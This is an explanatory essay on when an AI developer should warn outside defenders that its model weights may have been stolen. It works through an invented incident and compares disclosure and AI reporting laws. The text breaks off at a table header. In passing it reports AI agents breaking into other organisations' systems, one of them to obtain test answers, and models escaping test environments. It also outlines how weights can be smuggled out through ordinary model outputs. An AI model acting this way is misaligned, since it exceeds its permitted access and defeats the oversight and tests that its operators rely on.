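# When to Warn That AI Model Weights May Have Been Stolen: Notification Thresholds Before Theft Is Confirmed

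## What it means to suspect, but not know, that model weights were stolen

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with nearly random numbers and uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of them until the model can answer questions or write software. The finished numbers are stored in files, and anyone who has those files can run the model without its developer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their best models private and sell access to the models over the internet. If someone copies the files out of the company's systems without permission, security specialists call it exfiltration.

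A developer may see signs of exfiltration and still be unable to tell whether it happened. It then has to set a notification threshold, which is how strong the evidence should be before it warns the outsiders who would have to guard against the stolen model. A low threshold will sometimes lead to false alarms, while a high one risks warning of a real theft too late for defenders to use the information.

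### Why nothing goes missing

The files of an advanced model run to terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND on which later work in this area builds, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of that, but needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, which it may be possible to infer from the weights. A developer's research know-how is much harder to steal whole. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is scattered through code, conversations and people's heads, while weights form a single digital object.

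A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. It controls a hosted model because the model runs on machines it owns or rents, where it can watch what customers do and close their accounts. That oversight recently allowed Anthropic to ban accounts that had misused its Claude models, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. When a stolen copy runs on someone else's hardware, the developer has no account to close, and the new owner can remove the model's safety training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this argument about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports his view that after release a developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. The same is true of a stolen copy,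 except that the release of an open-weight model is public and a theft may go unnoticed.

Copying a file also leaves the original unchanged, so the developer's service keeps running, customers notice nothing, and no files are missing from the servers. The only traces are side effects of the copying, such as a login at an odd hour, a large read, or a burst of outgoing traffic. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaks came to light because a copy appeared in public, which immediately confirmed them. A spy agency that wants to use a model quietly has no reason to post it. Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters,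 autumn 2026) that few cases of stolen weights had come to light. This could mean that such thefts are rare or that they are seldom detected.

### An invented incident

Tarn is an invented developer whose best model takes up 2 terabytes and is good at finding flaws in software. Someone uses stolen credentials to download large files from Tarn's model registry (the internal store of finished models), and a similar volume of data is then sent to outside storage. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes this pattern.

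At 2:40 a.m. on day 0, a monitor flags an engineer's account for reading far more from the registry than a routine lookup needs. Tarn gets several such alerts a month, and nearly all come from forgotten scheduled jobs. If Tarn warned anyone now, it could tell them only that an alarm had gone off.

On day 1 the engineer explains that she was asleep. Someone had taken over a login session from her laptop. Tarn now knows it had an intruder and could disclose the intrusion.

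By day 4 the staff have gone through the registry's records. The intruder opened every weight file of the best model and copied them all to a staging server, a machine inside Tarn's network that holds data before it is moved elsewhere. Tarn can now tell defenders that an intruder made a full copy, and that the copy its staff found is still inside the company.

The network records arrive on day 6 and are inconclusive. Over the two nights after the alert, the staging server sent 3.1 terabytes of encrypted data to a commercial cloud provider. But Tarn's backups go from the same server to the same provider, and two nights of backups total anywhere from 1 to 3.5 terabytes. The log that would identify the receiving accounts has an eleven-hour gap. Transferring the weights at one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, so either a theft or an ordinary night of backups could have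 taken place entirely within the gap.

On day 19 the cloud provider replies to Tarn's request for help. Someone had used a stolen card to open a second account a week before the alert, and that account received data from Tarn's network on the first night. The account's owner has since emptied and closed it, and the provider kept no record of what the data was or how much arrived.

On day 80 Tarn closes the investigation. No copy has surfaced and nobody has offered one for sale. The investigators write that the weights probably left Tarn's systems, and unless a copy turns up, they will never be able to reach a firmer conclusion.

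Tarn could have sent a warning on any of these days, and different terms describe its evidence at different points. Suspicion means specific signs that a theft may have happened, and Tarn has those by day 1. Reasonable belief is a legal standard, met when the known facts would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the theft happened, even without proof. Tarn surely meets it on day 19, and lawyers could argue about whether it does on day 6. Confirming the theft would take direct evidence, such as a recovered copy or a complete record of the transfer, which Tarn never gets. If Tarn warns on day 6, it may therefore never learn whether the warning was a false alarm.

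### Three questions inside one word

"Breach" covers at least three separate questions: whether an intruder got in, whether the intruder reached the weights, and whether the weights left the network. Tarn could answer the first on day 1 and the second on day 4, but it closed the case without a certain answer to the third. Each answer comes from a different set of records (logins, storage, and network traffic), and a yes to one question makes a yes to the next more likely but not certain. An intruder who got in might have come for customer data, and one who staged the weights might have lost the connection before sending them anywhere.

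The facts of real incidents also emerge gradually. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents involved were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The attack targeted the answers to a test and did not involve stolen weights, but it shows a victim disclosing its initial findings while much of the story was still missing.

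The three questions do not always come in order. An employee with legitimate access does not have to break in, and the weights could leave without anyone downloading them from the registry. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a thief who smuggles them out in small pieces hidden in the model's ordinary answers. It describes its detection signals as "probabilistic indicators rather than definitive evidence of compromise", which is also true of most of Tarn's evidence.

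Keeping the questions apart matters because a threshold must specify both how sure the developer must be and what it must be sure of. In April 2026, US senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies what each would tell the government if it "detects, suspects, or reasonably assesses" that a foreign-linked actor had accessed, copied or exfiltrated its weights (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The question combines three degrees of certainty with three events, which makes nine possible thresholds, and a company could answer truthfully without making clear which one it meant.

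Whether a company must report can depend as much on which event the rule covers as on how certain the company must be. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would make unauthorized access to weights a reportable incident even if no harm followed, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On day 4, Tarn is certain that someone accessed the weights but only suspects that they left. A rule about access would therefore require Tarn to report on day 4 even if it demanded certainty, while a rule that demanded certainty that the weights had left would never require a report. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists access, theft, attempted theft and evidence of exfiltration in a single clause.

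### Copying the answers is a different act

Much of what newspapers and politicians call model theft does not involve copying the weights. Sometimes it is unauthorized use of a hosted model. In a memo reported by Fox News, OpenAI alleged that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek used third-party routers and masking techniques to get around OpenAI's geographic restrictions and harvest ChatGPT's outputs. The usual purpose is distillation, in which an older model answers questions in bulk and a new model trains on the answers until it can do much of what the older one does, as The Straits Times explains in *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A White House memo quoted by ASIS International contains the phrase "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this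 way since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Distillation is often described in words that also fit the theft of weights, which can cause confusion. One House bill against distillation is titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. An article in Just Security quotes the security entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch on "theft via distillation" and describes people "exfiltrating" data through OpenAI's public interface. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted" from American models, which a hurried reader could take to mean either distillation or stolen weights.

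Distillation and weight theft have little in common for someone deciding whether to send a warning. A distiller must query the model through the developer's own service, so the developer has records of the traffic and can cut it off. The result is an imitation built from the hosted model's answers, including any obtained by getting around its restrictions. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself, including abilities the developer trained it to withhold, and can use it where the developer sees nothing. Estimates of how often weights are stolen should therefore exclude distillation cases.

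### Who would need the warning

The defenders are those outside the developer who would have to guard against the stolen model: government agencies, operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals, the people who maintain widely used software, and security and biosecurity teams. Infrastructure operators are included because recent models can be good at attacking software and many operators have small security budgets. Anthropic held back the public release of its Mythos Preview model because it quickly finds and exploits critical security flaws, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). An ordinary cyber warning asks its readers to look for signs of an intruder and apply fixes; CISA, the US cyber defence agency, used roughly those words in 2025. A stolen model leaves no known fingerprint, so Tarn would have to ask for more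 general precautions, such as installing security updates faster, taking old systems off the open internet, keeping more people on watch, and screening orders for dangerous biological material more strictly. It could also ask defenders to report incidents. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, asked for the date, time, place and type of any incident and the equipment involved. Warnings also take time to reach defenders after they are issued. WaterISAC, in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), passed the September advisory on to water utilities two days after the agencies had released it.

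### Four answers

Tarn had four options for when to warn defenders. It could have waited for confirmation, because a warning prompts expensive work that is wasted if the warning turns out to be wrong. It could have warned on reasonable belief, around day 19 or perhaps day 6, once a sensible outsider with the same facts would have concluded that the weights had been stolen. It could have warned on suspicion, in the first days, with a short notice and the details to follow. Or it could have used graded notification, which means warning early, stating how probable the theft is and how good the evidence for that estimate is, and raising, lowering or withdrawing the warning as it learned more.

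No published paper seems to weigh these positions against one another for model weights. The closest technical work, such as *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), covers when a developer's own monitor should raise an alarm, which is Tarn's day 0, but not whom to call afterwards. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government system for AI incidents in general. The four positions therefore have to be pieced together from statutes and bills, company practice, and fields that have faced the same problem for longer, such as data-breach law and intelligence analysis. Some of this support is thin. The closest support for waiting is a line in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, which advises against reporting deadlines too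 short for thorough analysis. The support for graded notification is a single word in the September advisory, which, according to Defense One, said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation.

Company practice offers limited guidance. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement to share information about threats, including unauthorized access to their models. However, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of its use unclear. In the same survey, the institute found no information about any commitment by OpenAI to notify governments when its models cross a danger threshold. Banks and Grassley evidently expected such gaps, since their letter told any company without a notification policy to say so and explain why.

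## The case for waiting until theft is confirmed

A developer that has never decided when to warn anyone will probably end up waiting, because each day of an investigation gives it a reason to wait another day. But waiting can also be a deliberate policy, and many people have defended it for cyber incidents in general, though hardly anyone has for model weights in particular. The fullest record of their arguments comes from the response to a 2022 proposal by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that publicly traded companies disclose serious cyber incidents within days. The proposal drew more than 150 comment letters, and SEC (2023), the text of the final rule, sets out the objections and the agency's replies.

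### Reasons to hold back

Many of the letters argued that a short deadline would push companies into publishing tentative or wrong findings. Three warned of "false positives", incidents that look serious at first and turn out not to be. Tarn could easily have reported a false positive. On day 6 its staff could see 3.1 terabytes leaving for a cloud provider that also held its backups. If the provider had replied that all of it went to Tarn's own account, a warning sent that day would have been about two ordinary nights of backups. A first account can also understate an incident, as the login provider Okta found in 2023. The commenters worried mostly that a false report would move share prices. A developer that warned defenders would risk its credibility, since a hospital that paid for a weekend of emergency updates over a theft that never happened may not do so again.

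Twenty-two letters warned that a notice could tip off the attacker. An intruder who learns that the company has noticed him can wipe the logs or quickly finish the theft. On day 4 Tarn had found a full copy of its weights on a staging server but did not know whether the intruder had sent it anywhere. If he had not, an announcement would have given him a reason to hurry. Other attackers might also read the notice and try to exploit the same weakness at Tarn or at anyone else who uses the same supplier.

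Even a private question can alert a suspect. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports that Google noticed an engineer moving files to a personal account while he was in China and asked him about it. Less than a week later, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. This is one reason investigators like to work quietly. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton told the SEC that when the police are investigating an incident, delaying the report "may be critical to" the investigation's success.

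But the danger of tipping off an intruder ends once the company has contained the incident, because the intruder no longer has access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says an industry coalition objected to "premature public disclosure of uncontained or unmitigated security incidents". Rapid7, a security firm, told the SEC that companies can contain and mitigate the vast majority of incidents within 30 days. The argument therefore supports waiting a few weeks, whether or not the company ever learns what the intruder took. It may support a slightly longer wait if the intruder took model weights, because the police might hope to find the copy before the thief makes others.

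### The SEC's four-day clock

This dispute led to Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form US public companies use to report important events between their regular reports. A company must describe any cybersecurity incident it determines to be material, and file within four business days of that determination. An incident counts as material if a reasonable investor would very likely want to know about it before deciding what to do with the shares.

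The filing deadline runs from the company's determination, which can come well after it discovers the break-in. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings, notes that discovery, determination and filing can fall days or weeks apart. The SEC first proposed that companies decide "as soon as reasonably practicable". It softened this to "without unreasonable delay" after commenters objected that companies would have to decide before they had enough information.

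This rule supports waiting less than it seems to. A company may not postpone its filing because an investigation is still open, according to a summary on JD Supra. If it lacks some of the facts, it files anyway, states what it does not know, and amends the filing within four business days of finding out. Putting off a board committee's meeting to avoid a decision counts as unreasonable delay.

The SEC's definition of an incident includes an unauthorized event that "jeopardizes" the confidentiality of information, so theft does not have to be proven. The agency added that when an intruder reaches a company's "crown jewels", the company may know enough to call the incident material even though its information is incomplete. Tarn's weights are surely its crown jewels, and by day 4 it knew that an intruder had copied them. If Tarn were a public company and decided that day that the incident was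 material, its filing would be due between day 8 and day 10. The cloud provider did not reply until day 19, and the investigation ran to day 80.

The SEC refused commenters' requests to let companies delay disclosure until they had contained the incident, or for as long as the police were investigating. It accepted that a notice might still tip off some attackers, but judged that investors' need for timely information justified the risk. People who keep a hospital's network running seem to have at least as good a claim to a timely warning as shareholders, although they would need more detail than the SEC requires in order to act on it. The final rule dropped even the proposed requirement that companies state whether anyone had stolen data.

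The SEC allowed one exception. If the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company may delay its filing for up to 30 days, and then for up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final period of up to 60 days, on national security grounds only. After those 120 days, any further delay needs a special order from the SEC. Under Department of Justice guidelines, the company must give the facts behind its belief that disclosure would be dangerous, and the Attorney General must act within four business days of the company's determination. According to SEC staff guidance that PwC reproduces, a company whose request is refused or unanswered must still file on time. *Cybersecurity Incidents* describes the exception as rarely used.

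Other rules give law enforcement more power to delay notice. The federal rule on health data breaches requires an organisation to delay its notices if a law enforcement official asks in writing and specifies for how long. A rule for telephone companies, as the SEC described it in 2023, required them to notify the Secret Service and the FBI first and then make no public disclosure for seven business days. Some state AI laws don't require a report of stolen weights, even after the theft is confirmed, unless someone has been injured.

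Public companies often disclose incidents they have not declared material. In May 2024 an SEC official discouraged them from using Item 1.05 for incidents that were not material, according to Debevoise (2025). Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies that had disclosed new incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024, 15 under Item 1.05 and 26 under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events. Some of the 26 may have wanted to avoid the word "material", but they did not wait until disclosure was required. The SEC has since begun a line-by-line review of its main non-financial disclosure rules, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), so its requirements may loosen.

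### Two AI companies with open investigations

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, to help them strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar. Later that month Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorized users had accessed the model. The next day Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It had so far detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

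The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*, which relays the BBC's reporting, adds that the users got in through someone who was allowed to work with Anthropic's models under a contract. An outside security executive thought it was probably a misuse of access rather than a classic hack. The reports are about people using the model, not stealing its weights.

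Anthropic claimed only what it had established, as advocates of waiting would want, but Bloomberg's story determined when it spoke publicly. A developer that plans to investigate in silence is relying on everyone who knows about the incident to keep it from reporters. If someone talks, defenders hear the news without any advice on how to respond.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On 5 October, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, cameras reportedly caught an engineer returning to the room and looking behind the television. The same day, staff found a second device in a bag he had allegedly left elsewhere in the office. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that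 federal agents arrested him that Friday and that OpenAI spoke publicly the following Tuesday. Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The charge is unproven, but if the prosecutors' account is right, OpenAI's two weeks of silence helped the investigation, because the engineer would probably not have gone back to look for the first device after reading about it in the news.

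### What "no evidence" leaves open

OpenAI said publicly that "at this time" it had "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" its model weights, code or customer data. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) quotes the full wording. "At this time" leaves room for a later finding, and "this individual" covers only one person. The listed assets also don't include conversations in the conference room, which a microphone would pick up. Tom's Guide reports that security staff could not read the device's encrypted storage, so they could not learn from it what had been recorded. The statement is not misleading, but OpenAI did not claim in it that the weights are safe.

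"We have no evidence that the weights left" is more reassuring when the search was likely to detect a theft, but a developer that finds nothing can truthfully say it however weak the search was. Suppose that 20 of 100 incidents that look alike at the outset are real thefts, and that the search never mistakes an innocent case for a theft. A thorough search that detects 90% of thefts will find 18 of them, leaving 82 incidents with no evidence of theft, of which 2 (about 2%) are thefts. A weak search that detects 30% will find only 6, leaving 94 incidents with no evidence, of which 14 (about 15%) are thefts. If the relevant logs do not exist, the search finds nothing and the chance of theft stays at 20%.

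Tarn could have issued that statement on day 4, when the network records had not yet arrived and its staff had no evidence that anything had left the company. Two days later they would have struggled to defend the same words, even if the intruder had done nothing in between, because Tarn had started looking where evidence would be.

A search can also miss evidence that exists. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorization. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth, which the July investigation had overlooked, according to TECH+'s *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026). These were not thefts of weights, but Anthropic missed a case even though it was investigating the behaviour of its own models.

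A more useful statement would list the records the staff examined, the period they covered, and any gaps in them. Tarn's would have to mention the eleven hours missing from its log. Companies do speak plainly once they have an answer. After the engineer's arrest in 2024, Google said that it had investigated and "found that this employee stole numerous documents", though he had not yet answered the accusation in court. Outsiders had little to defend against while Google kept quiet, because the files concerned its data centres. The theft of a model that was good at attacking software would put them at much greater risk.

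### When confirmation never comes

Tarn's investigators concluded on day 80 that the weights had probably been stolen. If Tarn had been waiting for confirmation, it would never have warned anyone, even though its own staff believed the theft had happened. Many investigations end without confirmation, often because the logs are incomplete. Waiting for proof also works worst against the thieves who matter most. When a model leaks publicly, as Meta's and Mistral's did, proof arrives just as defenders can learn of the leak from the news. When a spy agency steals a model, proof may never arrive, so a developer waiting for it would stay silent when defenders have no other way of finding out.

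Supporters of waiting can answer that a developer may stay quiet publicly and still tell someone in confidence. OpenAI took its recording device to the FBI before it said anything publicly. The SEC states that a company may alert similar companies and the government immediately after discovering an incident, before deciding whether the incident is material. The SEC said this to reassure a commenter who feared that companies would stop sharing such information if others could later use it to question their disclosure decisions. Confidential help might have served Tarn well, because investigators with legal powers could perhaps have got the cloud provider's answer before day 19, while the second account still had something in it.

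That deals with much of the worry about tipping off the thief, but it gives up part of the original position. If Tarn tells the FBI and a rival developer about the incident on day 1, it is waiting for confirmation only before it tells the water utilities, hospitals and software maintainers, who would have to do most of the defending. A confidential inquiry doesn't get their software updated, and a thief who has the model can use it against them while the inquiry continues.

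A developer could limit the damage from waiting by setting a deadline. For example, it might promise to warn defenders once it had locked the intruder out, or after 30 days at the latest. That would preserve most of what the SEC's commenters wanted, including time to investigate without disruption. But the developer might still have no proof by then, and it would have to decide how much evidence short of proof was enough to justify a warning.

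## The case for warning on reasonable belief

Lawmakers have faced a similar problem with stolen personal data. A company that finds an intruder in its customer database often cannot prove that the intruder copied anything, but its customers need to know before there is proof, which may never come. Many breach laws therefore require the company to act once it has good reason to believe that someone took the data. A developer could likewise warn defenders once it reasonably believes that someone has stolen its model weights.

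Under a reasonable-belief threshold, Tarn would have sent a warning even though it never got proof, and defenders would not have heard about the several registry alerts a month that come to nothing. Outsiders could also check the decision afterwards. A court can establish what Tarn's staff knew on a given day and judge what they should have concluded, which is much easier than finding out what they privately suspected.

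### What counts as a reasonable belief

New York's new AI law and one of the federal bills both use the phrase "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Even a strong hunch does not meet that standard. If Tarn's head of security had felt sure on day 0 that spies were in the network, with only a routine registry alert to go on, Tarn would have had no duty to report. On day 1, the staff learned that the engineer was asleep and that someone had taken over her session. Those facts supported a belief that an intruder had been reading the registry, though they did not show whether the weights had been stolen.

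None of these laws puts a number on "reasonable belief", and the threshold may be lower than "more likely than not". In *Texas v. Brown* (1983), four justices of the US Supreme Court wrote that probable cause, a related standard in criminal law, does not require a belief to be more likely true than false. A developer that estimated a 40% chance of theft could not safely assume that it was below the threshold.

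Small differences in wording also matter. New York's rule applies once the developer learns facts that would justify the belief. Other rules apply when a company "reasonably believes" something, which on an ordinary reading means that it must actually hold the belief and have good grounds for it. Suppose a Tarn executive read the day 4 records and refused to draw the obvious conclusion. New York's rule would still apply, but under the other wording his lawyers could at least argue that he never held the belief.

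Either version is stricter about timing than the SEC's rule for public companies, whose deadline runs from the company's own determination that an incident is material. In 2024, when CISA proposed rules under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), it explained how it would apply the reasonable belief standard. It accepted that a company may need some preliminary analysis to rule out innocent causes, but expected this to take hours rather than days in most cases. It also expected technical specialists rather than executives to form the belief. Tarn was slow by that measure, since its staff needed four days to go through the registry's records.

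A company cannot delay its notification deadline by ignoring what its own staff have found. The US rule on health data under HIPAA, the health privacy law, is the most explicit about this. It treats a breach as discovered on the first day that any member of the workforce, other than the culprit, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. American courts have a narrower doctrine, wilful blindness, for people who believe something is very probably true and deliberately avoid finding out.

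The reporting clauses in New York's AI law and the two main House bills contain no such diligence test. They would apply to a developer that suppressed its staff's findings, but perhaps not to one that never kept the logs, because it would have learned no facts on which to base a reasonable belief. New York's law and one of the bills separately require large developers to publish and follow a plan for securing their weights, which may partly address this gap. A developer with poor logs could still reach a reasonable belief much later than a careful one facing the same intrusion.

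### How breach law uses the standard

California's breach notification law, which took effect in 2003, was the first in the United States. Section 1798.82 of the Civil Code requires a business to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information "was, or is reasonably believed to have been, acquired by an unauthorized person". The business does not have to find the data for sale first. Since January 2026, businesses have generally had 30 days from discovering a breach to send notices.

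"Acquired" is hard to apply because an intruder who could have opened a database may not have done so. New York's breach law lists signs of acquisition that a company may consider. For example, an unauthorized person may physically have the information, as with a stolen laptop, or someone may have downloaded it, copied it, or used it to open fraudulent accounts. In 2019 New York extended the law to cover unauthorized access even where nobody acquired the data.

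On day 4 Tarn had clear signs of copying. It is debatable whether the intruder had also acquired the weights. The copy was on Tarn's own server, but someone who controls a server can arguably do what he likes with the files on it. Signs of use would be much harder to find. A bank customer notices a loan she never took out, but a stolen model leaves no known identifying trace in the attacks it helps with.

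HIPAA puts the burden of proof on the organisation that lost control of the data. Until 2013, the organisation had to give notice only if the incident posed a significant risk of harm. The Department of Health and Human Services dropped that test partly because some organisations had read it as setting a much higher threshold than the department intended. Now any access that the rule does not permit counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. It must consider at least four factors: what the information was, who gained access to it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

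Tarn would have failed this test on day 6. An unknown person with a hijacked session had opened every weight file of its best model, and the log that might have shown whether the files were stolen had an eleven-hour gap. Such a gap makes a warning less likely to be required under an ordinary reasonable-belief rule, because fewer facts point to theft, but more likely under HIPAA's presumption, because the company needs the missing records to show that the risk was low. If the main worry is developers who keep bad logs, HIPAA's rule is the better one to copy.

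European law seems to require stronger evidence. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* interpret awareness as "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may first investigate for a short period, during which it does not count as aware. If the facts are incomplete at the deadline, it can report in stages, and the guidelines note that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

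One of the board's examples is a lost USB key holding unencrypted data. The organization may never learn whether anyone read the data, but it must still report the loss because it has certainly lost access to the data on the key. That reasoning does not apply to weights, because copying a model leaves the original in place. A European-style rule for weights would have to either treat unauthorized access as the breach or wait for some certainty that the files had been copied out.

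CIRCIA fits Tarn's situation more closely because it concerns attacks on infrastructure rather than personal data. It requires covered companies to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. CISA's proposed rule would cover most larger companies in sixteen sectors, including information technology, so it would arguably apply to a large AI developer. The duty begins only when a final rule takes effect, and in 2025 CISA moved its target date for that rule to May 2026.

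### State AI laws that wait for an injury

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after determining that one has occurred, or after learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had wanted to follow California, which gave companies 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In negotiations, legislative leaders won the shorter deadline and lower standard of evidence.

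But the legislature also accepted a much narrower definition of an incident. In the July 2025 version of the bill, as summarized by the law firm Willkie (2025), a "safety incident" included events giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which could have covered the theft of a dangerous model. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Summaries of the earlier bill still circulate and make the law look broader than it is.

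California's SB 53 defines the incident in the same words, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, and Illinois's SB 315 has the same limit. New York's low standard of evidence therefore makes little difference in a theft like Tarn's. The developer needs grounds to believe both that someone took or accessed the weights and that this led to a death or injury. If an attack shut down a hospital three months after the intrusion at Tarn and a patient died, Tarn would probably have no way to tell whether its model had contributed.

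New York also gives a developer just 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only once it has hurt someone, so this faster rule does not require an earlier warning. A second part of the definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage, but it also applies only after the harm has occurred. Tarn could have recovered a complete copy of its weights from a criminal's computer and still had no duty under the RAISE Act to report the theft.

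### The House bills and the European code

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the bill that would go furthest. It copies much of the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement, so any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would qualify. (A frontier model is, roughly, one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.) The developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it had occurred. A violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it continued.

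The bill's definition also covers any loss of control of a model. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this to mean that a model breaking out of its test environment would require a report within 72 hours. If that is right, the office receiving the reports would have to separate possible thefts from many other incidents.

Another bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give a developer seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. Besides access and theft, the bill covers attempted theft if the developer reasonably judges that the attempt had a credible prospect of succeeding. It also covers near misses, where a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it. Had Tarn's intruder copied the weights to the staging server and then lost his connection,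 Tarn would still have had something to report. The duty would apply only to developers designated by the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days after enactment to choose them.

This bill answers one of the main complaints about early reporting, that companies would have to commit themselves before they understood what had happened. The first report only has to include what the developer knows at the time, with supplements to follow. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court, and governments could not use its contents to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Governments could still build a case from information they obtained elsewhere.

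Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement. This applies whether they have established a causal link between the model and the breach or only suspect one with reasonable likelihood. The wording is better suited to a model that attacks somebody than to one that is stolen. Still, the code does not make reporting a stolen model depend on an injury, so on this point it is currently stricter for signatories than any of the three state laws.

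Neither House bill was law at the start of December 2026. The AI Incident Reporting Act was introduced on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July and went to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

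A new version of the FRONTIER Act is likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that one of the bill's two lead sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The revision would expand incident reporting. It would also let stricter state laws stand, according to the outline Trahan released on 19 November. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan had not published the full text of the revision ten days after releasing the outline.

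Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects opportunities for bipartisan AI legislation but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). From January, therefore, American developers will probably have duties triggered by reasonable belief under New York's law, though these rarely apply to stolen weights, and no such duties under a federal AI statute.

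### When Tarn would have had to report

The table assumes that each rule is in force and covers Tarn. It gives a range where lawyers could disagree about the day the clock started.

| Rule | Event that counts | Evidence needed | Time allowed | Tarn's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
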